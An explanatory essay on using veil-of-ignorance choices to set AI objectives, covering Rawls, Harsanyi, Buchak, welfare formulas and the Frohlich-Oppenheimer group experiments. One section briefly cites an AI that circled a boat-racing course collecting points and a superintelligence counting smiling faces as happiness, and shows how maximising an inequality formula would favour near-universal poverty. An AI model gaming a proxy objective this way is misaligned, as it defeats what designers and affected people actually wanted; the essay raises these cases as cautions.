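# Veil-of-ignorance choices as a way to set the objectives of AI

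## What does a veil-of-ignorance question ask, and what could an AI use from the answer?

A veil-of-ignorance question asks people to choose a rule, a society or a world without knowing which position in it will be theirs. Economists and philosophers have used such questions to think about justice since the mid-twentieth century, and the philosopher John Rawls gave the device its name in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). More recently, researchers have proposed using it to decide what AI systems should aim at. If people who cannot favour themselves would pick a rule, perhaps an AI should follow it.

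A veil-of-ignorance question might compare two societies that differ only in their incomes. In society A, yearly incomes run from £20,000 to £100,000, with an average of £60,000. In society B, they run from £30,000 to £70,000, with an average of £50,000. You will live in one of them as a member picked at random. Which is better?

Costa-Font and Cowell (2024), in *Specific Egalitarianism?*, put this pair of societies to some of the people they surveyed in England, except that each respondent chose for an imaginary grandchild whose place in society nobody could know. Society A pays £10,000 more on average but £10,000 less at the bottom. This trade-off makes the question harder than the example Gabriel and McKee (2023) use to explain the veil in *How can we build human values into AI?*, in which a friend cuts a birthday cake without knowing which slice will be theirs. Cutting the cake equally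 doesn't make it smaller, but equality in society B lowers the average by £10,000, so the answer depends on how the person weighs that loss. Researchers use the term elicitation for giving people structured choices to learn how they weigh such things.

Several simple rules would settle the choice. The maximisation principle favours the option with the highest total or average, whoever receives it, which is A. Maximin favours the option whose worst outcome is best, which is B. A floor constraint maximises the average once everyone has a set minimum. With a floor of £20,000 the choice is A, but with a floor of £25,000 only B qualifies. A prioritarian principle gives extra weight to the worse off without ignoring everybody else, so the choice depends on how much extra weight they get.

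People rarely apply a rule so explicitly, and two different attitudes can lead them to choose B. One is risk aversion, a preference for a safer gamble for oneself over one with a higher average payoff. A risk-averse person might choose B because the grandchild could be the one on £20,000. The other is inequality aversion, a preference for a more equal distribution among people, even if the average is lower. Someone with this attitude might choose B even if the grandchild's own income were guaranteed.

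### Rawls's original position

Rawls wanted to know which principles should govern the basic institutions of a democratic society, such as its constitution, property law and economy. He imagined an "original position" in which representatives of free and equal citizens must agree on those principles once, with no chance to renegotiate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the parties choose from a list of conceptions of justice from the Western tradition rather than bargaining or drafting principles from scratch. The list includes several versions of utilitarianism (roughly, the view that the best arrangement produces the most well-being). The parties compare the conceptions in pairs and unanimously agree on the one that remains after these comparisons.

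The veil of ignorance is the limit on what these parties know. They do not know their class, wealth, race, gender, intelligence, strength, religion, values or attitude to risk, or the history and wealth of their own society. They know general facts of economics, psychology and biology, and that resources are moderately scarce. They know that whatever they turn out to want from life, they will need what Rawls calls primary goods: rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions of self-respect. Each party tries to secure an adequate share of these for the person it represents, without envy or special kindness towards the others.

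The parties are self-interested, but the result is still supposed to be fair. In an older device, Adam Smith's impartial spectator, the person judging is impartial because they have no stake in the decision. Rawls's parties do have a stake, but they don't know who they will turn out to be, so each has to consider how a principle would treat everyone.

Rawls concluded that the parties would choose equal basic liberties first. They would then allow economic inequalities only if the better positions are open to all under fair equality of opportunity and the worst-off gain as much as possible. Critics, most famously the economist John Harsanyi, dispute that rational choosers would do this.

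Nobody has been in the original position, and Rawls did not think anybody could be. Von Platz (2017), in *The Veil of Ignorance in Rawlsian Theory*, describes it as a device for sorting conceptions of justice by how well they fit ideas about democratic citizenship that its users already hold, so it gives no argument to someone who rejects those ideas. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement binds no one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the defence that the agreement is meant to help people discover what their own convictions about justice imply, not to create obligations.

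A survey respondent, unlike one of Rawls's parties, is a real person with their own finances and politics, and their answer is evidence about them. Rawls's parties are part of an argument, and he stipulated their motives. Much of the difficulty in using veil choices for AI comes from confusing respondents with these parties.

### Thick and thin veils

Veils differ in how much they hide. A thin veil, such as Harsanyi's, hides only who the choosers will be. They may still know how incomes are distributed, what everyone wants, and how likely they are to end up in each position. Rawls's thick veil also hides those odds and the choosers' own values. Davies, in *John Rawls and the "Veil of Ignorance"*, gives an example of what hiding the odds prevents. Someone who knew that their society was 90% Catholic could sensibly favour Catholics when setting rewards, since they would probably be one.

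Rawls had another reason to prefer a thick veil. People's preferences depend partly on the society they live in, and an unjust society can produce objectionable ones. Behind a thin veil, the preferences of racists in a segregated society count like any others, so a chooser who tries to satisfy as many preferences as possible may endorse segregation. A thick veil excludes those preferences, but it also leaves the parties with very little to reason with. Amartya Sen argued that they could not decide between several reasonable principles. Alasdair MacIntyre and Michael Sandel argued that nobody can choose principles rationally without knowing their main purposes in life. Rawls replied that people can know they will want liberty and resources to pursue their purposes without knowing what those purposes are.

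There is no neutral way to set the veil's thickness. Von Platz points out that people who disagree about it are disagreeing about justice, so whoever designs the veil has already made some of the moral decisions.

The question about societies A and B uses a thin veil. Respondents do not know the grandchild's income, but they keep their politics, their faith and their tolerance for risk. The question gives a range and an average for incomes but not the odds of each, and Costa-Font and Cowell assume that people treat every income in the range as equally likely. Rawls thought that anyone could enter the original position by reasoning within its restrictions, as a mathematician ignores personal facts while working on a proof. That may be true, but a researcher who asks respondents to do this cannot check that they did. In practice, veil experiments with real people mostly use thin veils.

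### Four things to choose between

Researchers have put quite different objects behind the veil, and the answers carry different information.

In the version closest to Rawls's, people choose between *principles*. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) asked people whether an AI assistant in a tree-harvesting game should help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible. A principle is short, people can debate it in public, and it covers cases nobody thought to ask about. But the chooser has to predict its consequences, and may get them wrong.

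An *income distribution*, by contrast, states the consequences directly. Societies A and B are income distributions, since they differ only in their numbers. A researcher can vary those numbers and compute how much average income a person gives up for a narrower range. The same format works for other goods. Costa-Font and Cowell also asked about life expectancy, for instance comparing a society where it runs from 40 to 80 years with one where it runs from 45 to 75, both with an average of 60. Respondents aren't told why some people have more, although many people would judge society A differently if its rich had worked harder than if they had been lucky.

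A *described society* supplies that missing background, including its laws and customs, who does which work, and how it treats dissenters. For example, a question might offer a choice between a rich country with an established church and a poorer one with full freedom of conscience. This is closer to what people care about when they say they would rather live in one place than another. It is also harder to interpret, because a single answer reflects views on liberty, money, religion and much else, and the researcher can't tell how much each one mattered.

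The last object is a *whole world with its inhabitants*. The options differ in how many people exist, in which generations, and perhaps in which animals or other sentient beings exist with them. The instruction "you will be a random member" is unclear here unless the chooser is also told which beings are in the draw, and whether choosing a world with fewer of them means a chance of not existing at all. An AI that affects future generations or animals faces choices of this form, so these questions are hard to avoid.

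### Why Gabriel proposed the veil for AI

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) brought the veil into the debate about what AI systems should pursue. Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, separates two problems. The technical problem is how to build an AI that reliably does what its designers specify. The normative problem, which the veil is meant to address, is what to specify when reasonable people hold conflicting moral views.

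One alternative is to ask people what they would choose, or observe their choices, and have the AI learn from the results. The best-known attempt is the Moral Machine, a very large online survey about dilemmas for self-driving cars. Gabriel objects that even unlimited data about what people choose can't establish what anyone ought to do, because people can be mistaken. They want things that harm them, and sometimes they want to harm others. People who have had little all their lives may also have learned to ask for little, so an AI that serves their stated preferences would prolong their deprivation. Weidinger and colleagues, including Gabriel, add that moral intuitions conflict, so someone must still make the trade-offs after collecting people's verdicts on single cases.

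The other alternative is to pick the best moral theory and build it into AI. Gabriel doubts that any existing theory is suitable, since each of the main candidates either has some strongly counterintuitive implications or leaves too much open. A deeper objection is that even if one theory were true and its supporters knew it, they still could not convince everyone else by evidence and argument, so building it into a powerful technology would mean imposing it on the rest.

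On this view, we need a fair way of choosing principles. Gabriel discusses three candidates: principles that different moral traditions already share, such as human rights; voting and other ways of combining individual views; and the veil. With the veil, the question is which principles people would choose for AI if they did not know who they were or what they believed. Gabriel guesses that they would want AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. He suggests more tentatively that they might insist on opportunities for human control and oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. In its strongest form, that last principle would require AI to benefit the world's worst-off people in order to count as aligned. The choices would probably differ between, for example, a personal assistant and a system that runs part of a health service.

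Those predictions were reached by reasoning alone and concern a thick veil. The experiments that followed, including DeepMind's, used real participants and a thin veil. This partly brings back the difficulty with polling, since the answers are again facts about what some people happened to choose. The veil removes the bias that comes from knowing one's own position, but ignorance, confusion and prejudices shared by a whole society can still affect the answers. Gabriel separately warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality.

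### From question to objective

Suppose the answers are still worth having. Getting from the question to an AI objective (whatever the system is built to pursue, whether a written principle or a function it maximises) takes three steps.

The respondent has to understand the options and choose as someone who might be anybody, and may fail to do either. When Costa-Font and Cowell asked follow-up questions in 2017, around 10% of respondents contradicted their earlier answer. Costa-Font and Cowell also concede that the veil is awkward to create in a survey because people know their place in society, so they framed the question around a grandchild. The answer should also stay the same when the question is reworded and when the veil is lifted. A person who stands by their choice after learning their position shows what Weidinger and colleagues call reflective endorsement.

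*From answer to inferred value.* "B is better" is not yet a value. To get one, Costa-Font and Cowell use a model from Carlsson, Daruvala and Johansson-Stenman (2005), in *Are People Inequality-Averse, or Just Risk-Averse?* It scores a society, from one person's point of view, as

y × Φ^(−γ)

where y is the person's income, Φ is the inequality of incomes (their standard deviation divided by their mean), and γ is the person's inequality aversion. Behind the veil, y is taken to be the average. If all incomes in the range are equally likely, Φ is about 0.385 in society A and 0.231 in society B. A person who finds the two equally good must then have

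γ = ln(60,000 / 50,000) / ln(0.385 / 0.231) ≈ 0.36

which means that cutting inequality by 1% is worth as much to them as 0.36% more income. Anyone who prefers B has a higher γ, and anyone who prefers A a lower one.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the respondent chose out of concern about inequality. Someone who does not care about inequality might treat the choice as a gamble and go by expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible incomes, weighted by their probabilities. Economists measure such a person's caution by relative risk aversion, which is zero for someone who considers only the average income. At a value of 2, with the standard utility function, society A is worth as much as a certain £49,700 and B as much as £47,200, so the person chooses A. At a value of 3, the figures are £44,700 and £45,800, so the person chooses B. Carlsson and colleagues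 found a median between 2 and 3. Ordinary caution can therefore produce the answer that corresponds to a γ above 0.36 in the model.

This is a small case of a general problem. Gabriel notes that any observed behaviour would be the best thing to do under many different goals. For the second step to hold, the researcher therefore needs further questions that separate the rival explanations. Alternatively, the researcher can ask people for their reasons directly. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes Moral Graph Elicitation, in which a language model interviews people about what they would attend to in a hard decision, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The method produces a map of considerations and of which ones are wiser, whereas a veil question produces a choice that somebody must then explain.

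*From inferred value to AI objective.* Lastly, the value must still mean what people meant by it when a powerful system pursues it. Gabriel cites an AI trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, which went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) mentions a proposal to have a superintelligent AI maximise human happiness, and the worry that the AI might measure happiness by counting smiling faces. In both cases, the system maximises a proxy for what people wanted.

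The formula for γ would be a dangerous proxy for an AI to maximise. It was proposed as a way to measure attitudes, and nobody has suggested giving it to an AI. But suppose it were used as a social welfare function, a formula that combines everyone's outcomes into one number for ranking societies. With γ at 0.36, societies A and B both score about 85,000, while a society in which everyone earns £1,000 a year, give or take a tenth of a penny, scores about 144,000. The score grows without limit as inequality approaches zero, so an AI that maximised it would accept almost any amount of poverty in exchange for perfect equality. The respondents who preferred B to A were comparing two comfortable societies, so their answers don't show that they would accept that trade.

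A written principle is less brittle, since whoever applies it can notice an absurd result, but it can also be applied too widely. Von Platz warns that Rawls built his veil for one question, justice in a democratic society, and that people who use it for workplaces, families or the environment misunderstand it. A principle that people chose for sharing out trees in a game, or incomes among grandchildren, needs a separate argument before it governs an AI that allocates hospital beds.

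## What should a rational person choose behind the veil?

Philosophers and economists have argued about this since the 1950s without settling it. The dispute is easier to follow with a simpler pair of societies than the one Costa-Font and Cowell used. In society A, half the people have an income of 20 and the other half have 100, in thousands of pounds a year. In society B, half have 40 and half have 60. The chooser has an even chance of being in either half. The averages are still 60 and 50, so someone who cares only about average income picks A. Someone who follows maximin picks B, where nobody has less than 40.

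### Harsanyi's argument for average utility

In 1945 the economist William Vickrey suggested judging societies as if one were about to join them, with an equal chance of ending up as any member. John Harsanyi turned this into an argument for utilitarianism in a 1953 note and in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He imagined an "impartial observer" who does not know which member of society she will be. She imagines having each person's stake in turn, unlike Adam Smith's spectator.

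The argument needs four premises. First, the observer has an equal chance of being each person. This is a moral stipulation, not a forecast, meant to give everyone's interests the same weight. Second, when she imagines being someone, she takes on that person's preferences as well as their circumstances. Third, she can compare how well off different people are on a single scale, so it makes sense to ask whether a monk on 20 is better off than a banker on 100. Fourth, she ranks gambles by expected utility.

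If there are n people with utilities u₁ to uₙ, each has a probability of 1/n, and the society is worth

(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

to the observer. That is its average utility, so she ranks societies exactly as a utilitarian would. (Average and total utility give the same ranking unless the number of people varies.) *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* counts this as one of three arguments Harsanyi gave for adding up utilities. The other two don't use a veil.

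Average utility is not average income, because an extra £10,000 usually does more for a person on £20,000 than for one on £100,000. A standard way to express this is the utility function

u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r)

where x is income and r is relative risk aversion. (At r = 1, the logarithm of x takes its place.) With r at 0, A wins. At 0.5, society A is worth as much to the observer as a certain income of 52.4, and B as much as 49.5, so she still picks A. At 1, the figures are 44.7 and 49.0, and she picks B. The switch comes just below r = 0.70. The median that Carlsson and colleagues found was far higher, so a fairly typical person who followed Harsanyi's reasoning to the letter would choose B. As r rises further, the value of each society falls towards its lowest income, and in the limit expected utility gives the same answer as maximin.

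So choosing the more equal society is not evidence against Harsanyi, because utilitarians can also favor a fairly equal distribution of money. But they accept a loss of utility for the worst-off person whenever it produces a larger gain in utility for someone else.

Rawls (1999), in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises. He imagines someone choosing which of several societies to join, who gradually loses knowledge of how far their talents will take them, then of what their talents are, and finally of what they want from life. If this person still assumes an equal chance of being anyone, their prospects in each society equal its average utility. Rawls disputes two of the assumptions: that people who know nothing about the odds should treat every position as equally likely, and that they have no aversion to risk.

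Rawls and Harsanyi mean different things by "utility", which is why the second complaint can make sense even though r is a measure of risk aversion. Harsanyi's utilities come from choices between gambles, so they already reflect any caution about risk. When Rawls discusses the average principle, he takes utility to be satisfaction measured without reference to risky choices. On that reading, a person could get as much satisfaction from the step from 60 to 100 as from the step from 20 to 60, and still refuse to stake one against the other. It isn't obvious that this would be irrational.

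### Rawls's case for maximin

Rawls thought maximin was a reasonable rule only in an unusual kind of situation, where the chooser cannot know the odds, cares little for anything above the minimum they can guarantee, and faces alternatives that could turn out intolerable.

Rawls argued that the parties in the original position are in that situation because a thick veil hides the odds. If his two principles (equal basic liberties, then fair opportunity with the greatest benefit to the worst-off) would produce a workable and reasonably efficient society, they guarantee everyone a satisfactory minimum. The parties then have little reason to try for more, especially because that minimum includes the basic liberties, which they would not risk for a chance at more money. Under a utilitarian principle, they might end up in a society that restricts some people's liberty because others gain more than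 those people lose.

Utilitarians usually answer that slavery and persecution would never maximise utility in practice, because they make people so miserable. Rawls replied that this calculation is speculative and that the parties would rather secure their liberties outright than have them depend on it. He also saw some value in citizens publicly telling one another that they don't wish the calculation had come out against these liberties.

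In his later work, Rawls gave the missing odds only a minor role and rested the argument on the satisfactory minimum and the intolerable alternatives. This makes the argument harder to apply to societies A and B. The question includes the odds, which matters less in the later version, but it contains nothing about liberty or about life on £20,000 being intolerable. The argument would apply only to respondents who already believe that such a life is intolerable, or who have no use for more than £40,000. Someone could therefore accept everything Rawls wrote about the original position and still choose A.

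### Harsanyi's attack and Rawls's replies

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), Harsanyi argued against maximin with an everyday decision. A New Yorker has two job offers, a dull and badly paid one in New York and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying there, which carries a small risk of dying in a crash. Because death is the worst outcome, a follower of maximin stays in New York, however safe the flight, and for the same reason can never cross a road. Harsanyi objected that maximin treats the worst possibility as if it were almost certain. He argued that in complete ignorance it makes more sense to treat the possibilities as equally likely and maximise expected utility.

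He also gave moral examples. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. The first is otherwise healthy, while the second is dying of cancer and would gain a few months at most. The cancer patient is worse off, so giving priority to the worst-off means treating that patient, even though the drug would help the other more.

Rawls anticipated the general problem. He compared a gamble that yields 0 or n with one that yields 1/n or 1. Maximin favours the second for every n. When n is 1,000, choosing by maximin means giving up a chance of 1,000 to guarantee at least 0.001 instead of 0. The same problem arises if we replace society A with one where half the people have £39,990 a year and half have £1 million. Maximin still favours B, because the worst-off are £10 a year better off there.

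Rawls answers that real societies don't face such choices. Where everyone has equal liberties and fair opportunities, and the economy is open and competitive, large gains at the top will generally come with gains at the bottom. He adds that his principle applies only to the basic institutions of society, not to smaller cases like the doctor's. Harsanyi replied in a postscript that it would be strange for the fundamental principles of morality to change with the number of people involved.

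This is a reasonable defence of a principle for real institutions. It is less useful to anyone using veil questions to find out what people value, because a survey can include the choices that Rawls sets aside. An AI that followed maximin literally might face those choices too.

In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) also called the principle of justice and the rule for choice under uncertainty "two very different things" and gave reasons for the first that do not depend on the second. He argued that a society must be able to justify its arrangements to all its members. Utilitarianism requires the people at the bottom to accept less so that people who already have more can gain further, which Rawls thought an extreme psychological demand. His own principle requires a sacrifice from the better-off, but they can bear it more easily because they are still the more fortunate.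 If this is right, Harsanyi's traveller is irrelevant. But the argument has then moved from what a rational gambler would pick to what people could accept once they know their position.

Maximin has a smaller problem even for those who accept priority for the worst-off. Suppose society C gives half its people 40 and the other half 100. C is better than B for half the population and worse for nobody, yet maximin ranks them equal. *Original position arguments* traces this objection to Amartya Sen. The usual fix is to compare the next-worst-off whenever the worst-off do equally well, which ranks C above B.

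### Buchak's middle position

Harsanyi's observer weights each possible outcome by its probability, while a follower of maximin gives all the weight to the worst one. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that a rational person can do something in between.

Her method starts from what the chooser is sure to get and adds the possible improvements. In society A, the chooser is sure of at least 20 and has a probability of 0.5 of getting 80 more. With linear utility, where every extra pound is worth the same, expected utility counts half of that 80, and A comes to 60. Buchak lets the chooser weight the improvement by some function of its probability instead. A cautious person might square the probability, so that a chance of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.25:

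A: 20 + 0.25 × 80 = 40

B: 40 + 0.25 × 20 = 45

This person chooses B, even though an extra unit of money is worth as much to them at 100 as at 20. Their caution comes entirely from the weight they give to the improvement. With these two societies, they choose B whenever that weight is below one third. A weight of zero gives maximin.

Buchak argues that this is rational because how much someone values each outcome, and how likely each is, don't determine how they should trade a worse scenario against a better one. Averaging is one way to do it, but she sees no reason to privilege it. She allows that some consistent attitudes are still unreasonable, such as that of a person who never leaves the house for fear of a car accident.

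That leaves a range of reasonable attitudes to risk, but the parties behind the veil need a single one. Buchak finds it by asking how we take risks for strangers. Suppose an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and it is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle agonising. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and help a pulled muscle slightly. You might gamble on heat for yourself, but you should choose ice for him unless you know he would take the risk. Knowing that most people would choose heat would not justify choosing it for him, whereas knowing that most people like chocolate ice cream is a decent reason to buy him chocolate. Buchak's principle is that when we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should assume the most cautious one that is still reasonable.

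If everyone behind the veil adopts that attitude, they agree on a prioritarian principle in which the extra weight depends on a person's rank, not on how badly off they are in absolute terms. Someone with 40 gets the extra weight in society B, where the others have 60, but would not get it in a society where the others had 20. The better-off still count. Buchak thinks they could fairly easily accept losing 20 units of utility so that the worse-off gain 10, but perhaps not losing 2,000 for the same gain.

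This is awkward for surveys, since Buchak wants to exclude respondents' own attitudes to risk. Using the typical attitude wouldn't help either. People tend to overweight small chances of both very good and very bad outcomes, so parties who did the same would give extra weight to the very richest as well as the very poorest. A question about someone else's place in society, like the one about the grandchild, may come closer to what she has in mind, although a grandchild is not a stranger.

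Buchak assumes without argument that the parties have equal chances of being anyone and can compare utilities. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, rejects both the assumption of equal chances and her hypothesis about risk. Buchak's paper covers only societies whose outcomes are certain. Nebel argues in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* that when outcomes are uncertain, Buchak's use of the veil can lead to recommending options that everyone affected would reject.

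A case with two people shows how this can happen. Under one policy, Ann gets 0 or 100 depending on a coin toss, and Bob gets 25. Under the other, both get 24. If Ann squares probabilities, the coin toss is worth 25 to her, so she prefers the first policy. Bob also prefers it, because he gets 25 instead of 24. Behind the veil, though, the first policy gives a quarter chance of 0, a half chance of 25 and a quarter chance of 100. Someone who squares probabilities values that gamble at about 18.8, and so chooses the second policy even though Ann and Bob both prefer the first. This is a serious problem for a method whose appeal was that it starts from what individuals would choose.

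### Who one is and what one gets

Harsanyi's observer faces both the imaginary chance of being one person or another and the real risks that people run in their lives. Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2010), in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, call the first "accidents of birth" and the second "life chances", and show that much of Harsanyi's conclusion depends on treating them as the same.

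Suppose two people need a kidney machine and there is only one. A hospital can give it to the first person or toss a coin. Behind the veil, Harsanyi's observer has a half chance of getting the machine either way, and so is indifferent between the two. The economist Peter Diamond objected that the coin is fairer because it gives both people a chance. Harsanyi answered that "the great lottery of (pre-)life" had already given everyone an equal chance of being the lucky one. The strength of that answer depends on whether the person who goes without the machine can take any comfort in an imaginary chance of having been someone else.

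Grant and colleagues keep most of Harsanyi's premises. The observer still adopts each person's preferences when imagining their life, each person still maximises expected utility over the risks they face, and the observer does the same over who she might be. They drop the assumption that the two sorts of chance are interchangeable. Provided people's preferences conflict enough that no option is worse for some and better for nobody, the value of a society becomes

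V = z₁φ₁(U₁) + z₂φ₂(U₂) + … + zₙφₙ(Uₙ)

where zᵢ is the observer's chance of being person i, Uᵢ is that person's expected utility, and φᵢ is a function that converts it into the observer's own terms. If the observer is indifferent between accidents of birth and life chances, every φ is a straight line and the result is Harsanyi's utilitarianism. If she prefers life chances, every φ is concave, which means that improving a person's prospects counts for more when those prospects are poor.

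In societies A and B as described so far, birth determines everyone's income. An observer whose utility is linear in income and whose φ is the logarithm values A at 44.7 and B at 49.0, so she picks B. If instead a coin tossed after everyone is born decides which half of the people in A gets 100, everyone in A has an expected income of 60. She then values A at 60 and picks it, although the final incomes are the same as before. Harsanyi's observer, with the same linear utility, would value A at 60 in both cases.

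The functions can also differ from person to person to allow for different attitudes to risk. Suppose one person would give up a 50% chance of some good for as little as half of it, and another would accept as little as a third. An observer who thinks them equally well off with equal shares would rather face the gamble in the first person's position. Taking such attitudes into account need not favour fairness. If everyone hates risk and the observer hardly minds it, she may prefer a society where people's fates are fixed by the time they are born, since that spares them the worry.

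The last part of the paper gives the strongest reasons to doubt that the veil will produce agreement. In the version associated with Vickrey, the observer imagines only other people's circumstances and judges them by her own tastes, so observers with different tastes will disagree. Harsanyi's observer adopts other people's tastes, but two such observers may still disagree about whose life is better. Even observers who agree about how well off everyone is can rank societies differently if they have different attitudes to the risk of being one person or another. To remove this disagreement, Harsanyi needs to equate the observer's utility with each person's welfare, and that welfare with the utility revealed by the person's own gambles. Grant and colleagues think this goes well beyond what rationality requires.

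### What a choice of B reveals

A respondent who picks B could be following any of several theories. For each society, the table gives the guaranteed income that would be equally good.

| How the person chooses | Society A | Society B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average income | 60 | 50 | A |
| Expected utility, r = 0.5 | 52.4 | 49.5 | A |
| Expected utility, r = 1 | 44.7 | 49.0 | B |
| Expected utility, r = 2 | 33.3 | 48.0 | B |
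| Linear utility, probabilities squared | 40 | 45 | B |
| Linear utility, φ logarithmic | 44.7 | 49.0 | B |
| Maximin | 20 | 40 | B |

Even this leaves out inequality aversion, which experimenters have tried to separate from risk aversion. One answer therefore doesn't reveal which principle the chooser followed, and the difference between principles would matter for an AI. Every method in the table except maximin ranks the society where half have 39.99 and half have 1,000 above B.

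More questions narrow down which rule a person follows. Suppose the choice is between a society where everyone has 60 and one where half have 59 and half have 61.2. A person who maximises expected utility with r at 2 chooses the unequal society, because curved utility makes little difference when the stakes are small. A person who squares probabilities values the unequal society at 59.55 and so prefers equality, as does a follower of maximin. If the better-off half have 70 instead of 61.2, the person who squares probabilities switches to the unequal society, but the follower of maximin still prefers equality.

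Expected utility with r at 1 and linear utility with a logarithmic φ give the same figures in the table, and they would for any two societies in which birth fixes every income. Only a question that includes a lottery after birth can distinguish a person who follows one theory from a person who follows the other. If a coin tossed after birth decides who is rich in society A, the person with the logarithmic φ switches from B to A, and the other still chooses B.

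## Which principles and societies do people choose?

Rawls and Harsanyi each worked out by reasoning alone what people behind the veil would choose. The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer thought this was why philosophers had not settled the question. In their view, nobody knows enough about other people's lives to predict what a mixed group would agree on after discussion. So they had groups of students make the choice in person and paid them according to what they chose.

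*Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987) tested Rawls's predictions that people would agree unanimously on a principle and that the principle would be maximin. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) describes the full series of experiments, which included 98 groups in the United States, Canada and Poland.

### The group experiment

Five students sat at separate desks and read a booklet about four principles. The first was maximin, which the booklet described as making the lowest income as high as possible. The second was the highest average income, which stood in for Harsanyi's view, although Harsanyi cared about average utility. The third was a floor constraint. The fourth was a range constraint, which picks the highest average income among the distributions where the gap between the richest and poorest stays below a set limit.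 Anyone who chose a floor or range constraint had to name a dollar amount. The students ranked the principles, passed a test on them, and ranked them again.

They then played four practice rounds for money. In each round, a student chose a principle, and the principle selected one of four income distributions. The student then drew a slip from a bag that assigned them to one of five income classes. These were the distributions in the first round, in thousands of dollars a year for a household:

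| Income class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 28 | 35 | 30 | 25 |
| Medium high | 25 | 30 | 29 | 22 |
| Medium | 20 | 25 | 28 | 19 |
| Medium low | 15 | 15 | 27 | 16 |
| Low | 12 | 10 | 6 | 13 |
| Average | 20 | 23.5 | 26 | 19 |

Maximin selects distribution 4, and the highest average selects distribution 3. A floor of $10,000 selects distribution 2, and a floor of $12,000 selects distribution 1. The experimenters paid $1 for every $10,000 of income. The slip also showed what the same draw would have paid under the other principles. A student who chose the highest average and drew the low class got 60 cents, and could see that they would have got $1.30 under maximin.

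After a third ranking, the five students had to choose one principle together. They knew that the experimenters would apply it to a new set of distributions, which they had not seen and which had higher stakes, and that each of them would again get a random income class. They could propose their own principles. They could end the discussion after five minutes if everyone agreed in a secret ballot, but the average discussion lasted about 25 minutes. To win, a principle had to beat every other one unanimously in secret votes. If none did, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

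This is still a thin veil, because the students knew their own politics, upbringing and career plans. One told the group of a plan to make a lot of money after the age of fifty. But the veil hides more than the question about the imaginary grandchild does, because the students did not know which distributions were on offer and so could not calculate which principle would pay best.

### What the groups chose

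In the basic version of the experiment, 23 of 34 groups chose a floor constraint, two chose a range constraint, one chose the highest average and one chose maximin. The other seven reached no agreement. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) repeats the experiment with AI agents and uses these 34 groups as the human baseline. Its figures for them match the table in the original book.

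But all seven failures happened in Poland, where the experimenters mistakenly told students to stop talking and vote after five minutes, and ended the session at the first deadlock. In North America, where students could return to the discussion after a failed vote, every group that needed a unanimous decision reached one. The baseline's failure rate of about 20% is therefore mostly an effect of the short time limit.

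Frohlich and Oppenheimer also varied the experiment to see whether the result depended on its details:

| Version | Groups | Floor | Maximin | Range | Highest average | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 34 | 23 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Losses instead of gains | 16 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Wider spread of incomes | 8 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wider spread and losses | 6 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
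| No mention of justice | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Income from work | 18 | 15 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 88 | 63 | 1 | 7 | 10 | 7 |

In the versions with losses, each student started the group stage with a $40 credit, and the chosen principle determined how much of it they would lose. The versions with a wider spread used practice distributions with lower incomes at the bottom and higher ones at the top. Frohlich and Oppenheimer expected both changes to draw attention to the worst outcome and so make groups more likely to choose maximin, but neither did. With losses, almost a third of the groups chose the highest average.

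Another version removed every reference to justice, in case students were choosing what they thought the experimenters wanted. The booklet instead described committee rules for distributing money. Four of the six groups still chose a floor, although six groups are too few to show much.

In the last version, the students earned their income by correcting spelling mistakes in passages by the sociologist Talcott Parsons. The pay rose from 25 cents for each of the first four mistakes to $3 for each one from the ninth onwards. The experimenters then taxed and redistributed the earnings according to the group's principle. When the students chose the principle, they did not know what the task would be, so they could not tell whether they would be good at it. Fifteen of the 18 groups chose a floor, three of those with a range constraint as well, and no group chose the highest average.

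Across all versions, 81 groups agreed on a principle, and 78% of them chose a floor. Only one chose maximin.

### Why a floor?

In the recorded discussions, students said that people without food or education could not get out of poverty, and that poverty would lead to crime, which costs everyone money. They also worried that too much redistribution would discourage work and that a range constraint would hold back people who might do well. One student wanted to be rich but said, "I don't want the feeling that there are people hungry."

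Most of these students drew their income class from a bag, so nothing they received depended on effort, and their arguments about incentives were about real economies. This makes the experiment more relevant to justice, but the votes reflect both the students' values and their beliefs about economics. A student who thought that generous welfare has no effect on work might have voted for a higher floor without caring more about the poor than other students did.

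A floor also works like insurance. The philosopher R. M. Hare, discussing Rawls in 1973, pointed out that people insure their houses because losing one would be a calamity, and that once insured, they are willing to take chances with the rest. He distinguished this from making the worst outcome as good as possible whatever the sacrifice. The economists Roger Howe and John Roemer had also predicted the result in 1981, with a mathematical model in which moderately risk-averse people choose a floor and leave incomes above it alone.

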